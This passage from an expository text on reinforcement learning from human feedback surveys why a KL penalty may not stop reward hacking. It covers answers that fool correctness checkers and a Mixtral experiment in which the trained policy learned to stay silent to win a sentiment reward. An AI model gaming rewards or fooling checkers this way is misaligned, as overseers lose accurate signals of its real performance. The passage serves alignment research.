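Kwa and colleagues give several replies. If quality and error are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring texts. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the base model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.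 Bounding the reward also avoids the problem, but clipping a reward whose large values matter, such as a trader's profit, creates a new error.

These replies assume that a reward model's errors are independent of the quality of the text, which is probably false. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

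A right-or-wrong checker has bounded rewards, but the base model may still produce answers that fool it. The exact step preserves the ratio of these answers to correct ones. If 20% of base responses are correct and 0.1% fool the checker, the answers that fool it end up as 0.5% of responses. On a problem that the base model solves correctly only 0.1% of the time, they end up as half. Tests for cheating should therefore concentrate on the hardest training prompts.

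### Base models that imitate

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the reference model instead of the reward. A base model predicts what people would write, and a careful predictor must assign some probability to things people would never do.

Their theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such explanation is that the people it imitates behave normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximizes the reward. Past data cannot count against this explanation, because it matches that data as well as the explanation that people always behave normally. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the normal explanation's weight. After the event, a trained policy can maximize reward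 indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the learner of about 14 nats. More training data helps very slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, the base model wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the KL from the base model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. After those, the base model was also likely to continue with silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the teacher's lines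 written by the base model over those of the 10-nat policy in 85% of comparisons, and over those of the 20-nat policy in 89%.

Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but silence was no rarer. Developers should therefore look at the KL of whole episodes, since a low KL per token can hide one decisive switch.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but not because it maximizes reward, and the ideal learner in the theorem cannot be computed. It isn't clear that another measure of distance would work better than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL rules out any behavior that has zero probability under the base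 model, but this helps little with a language model, which gives almost every text some probability.

The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It considers all sufficiently plausible explanations of its data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the model asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those considered, a policy within a given KL of the imitator is also within that KL of the people being imitated. No one yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models, and an agent tied to one might need frequent help and be less capable.
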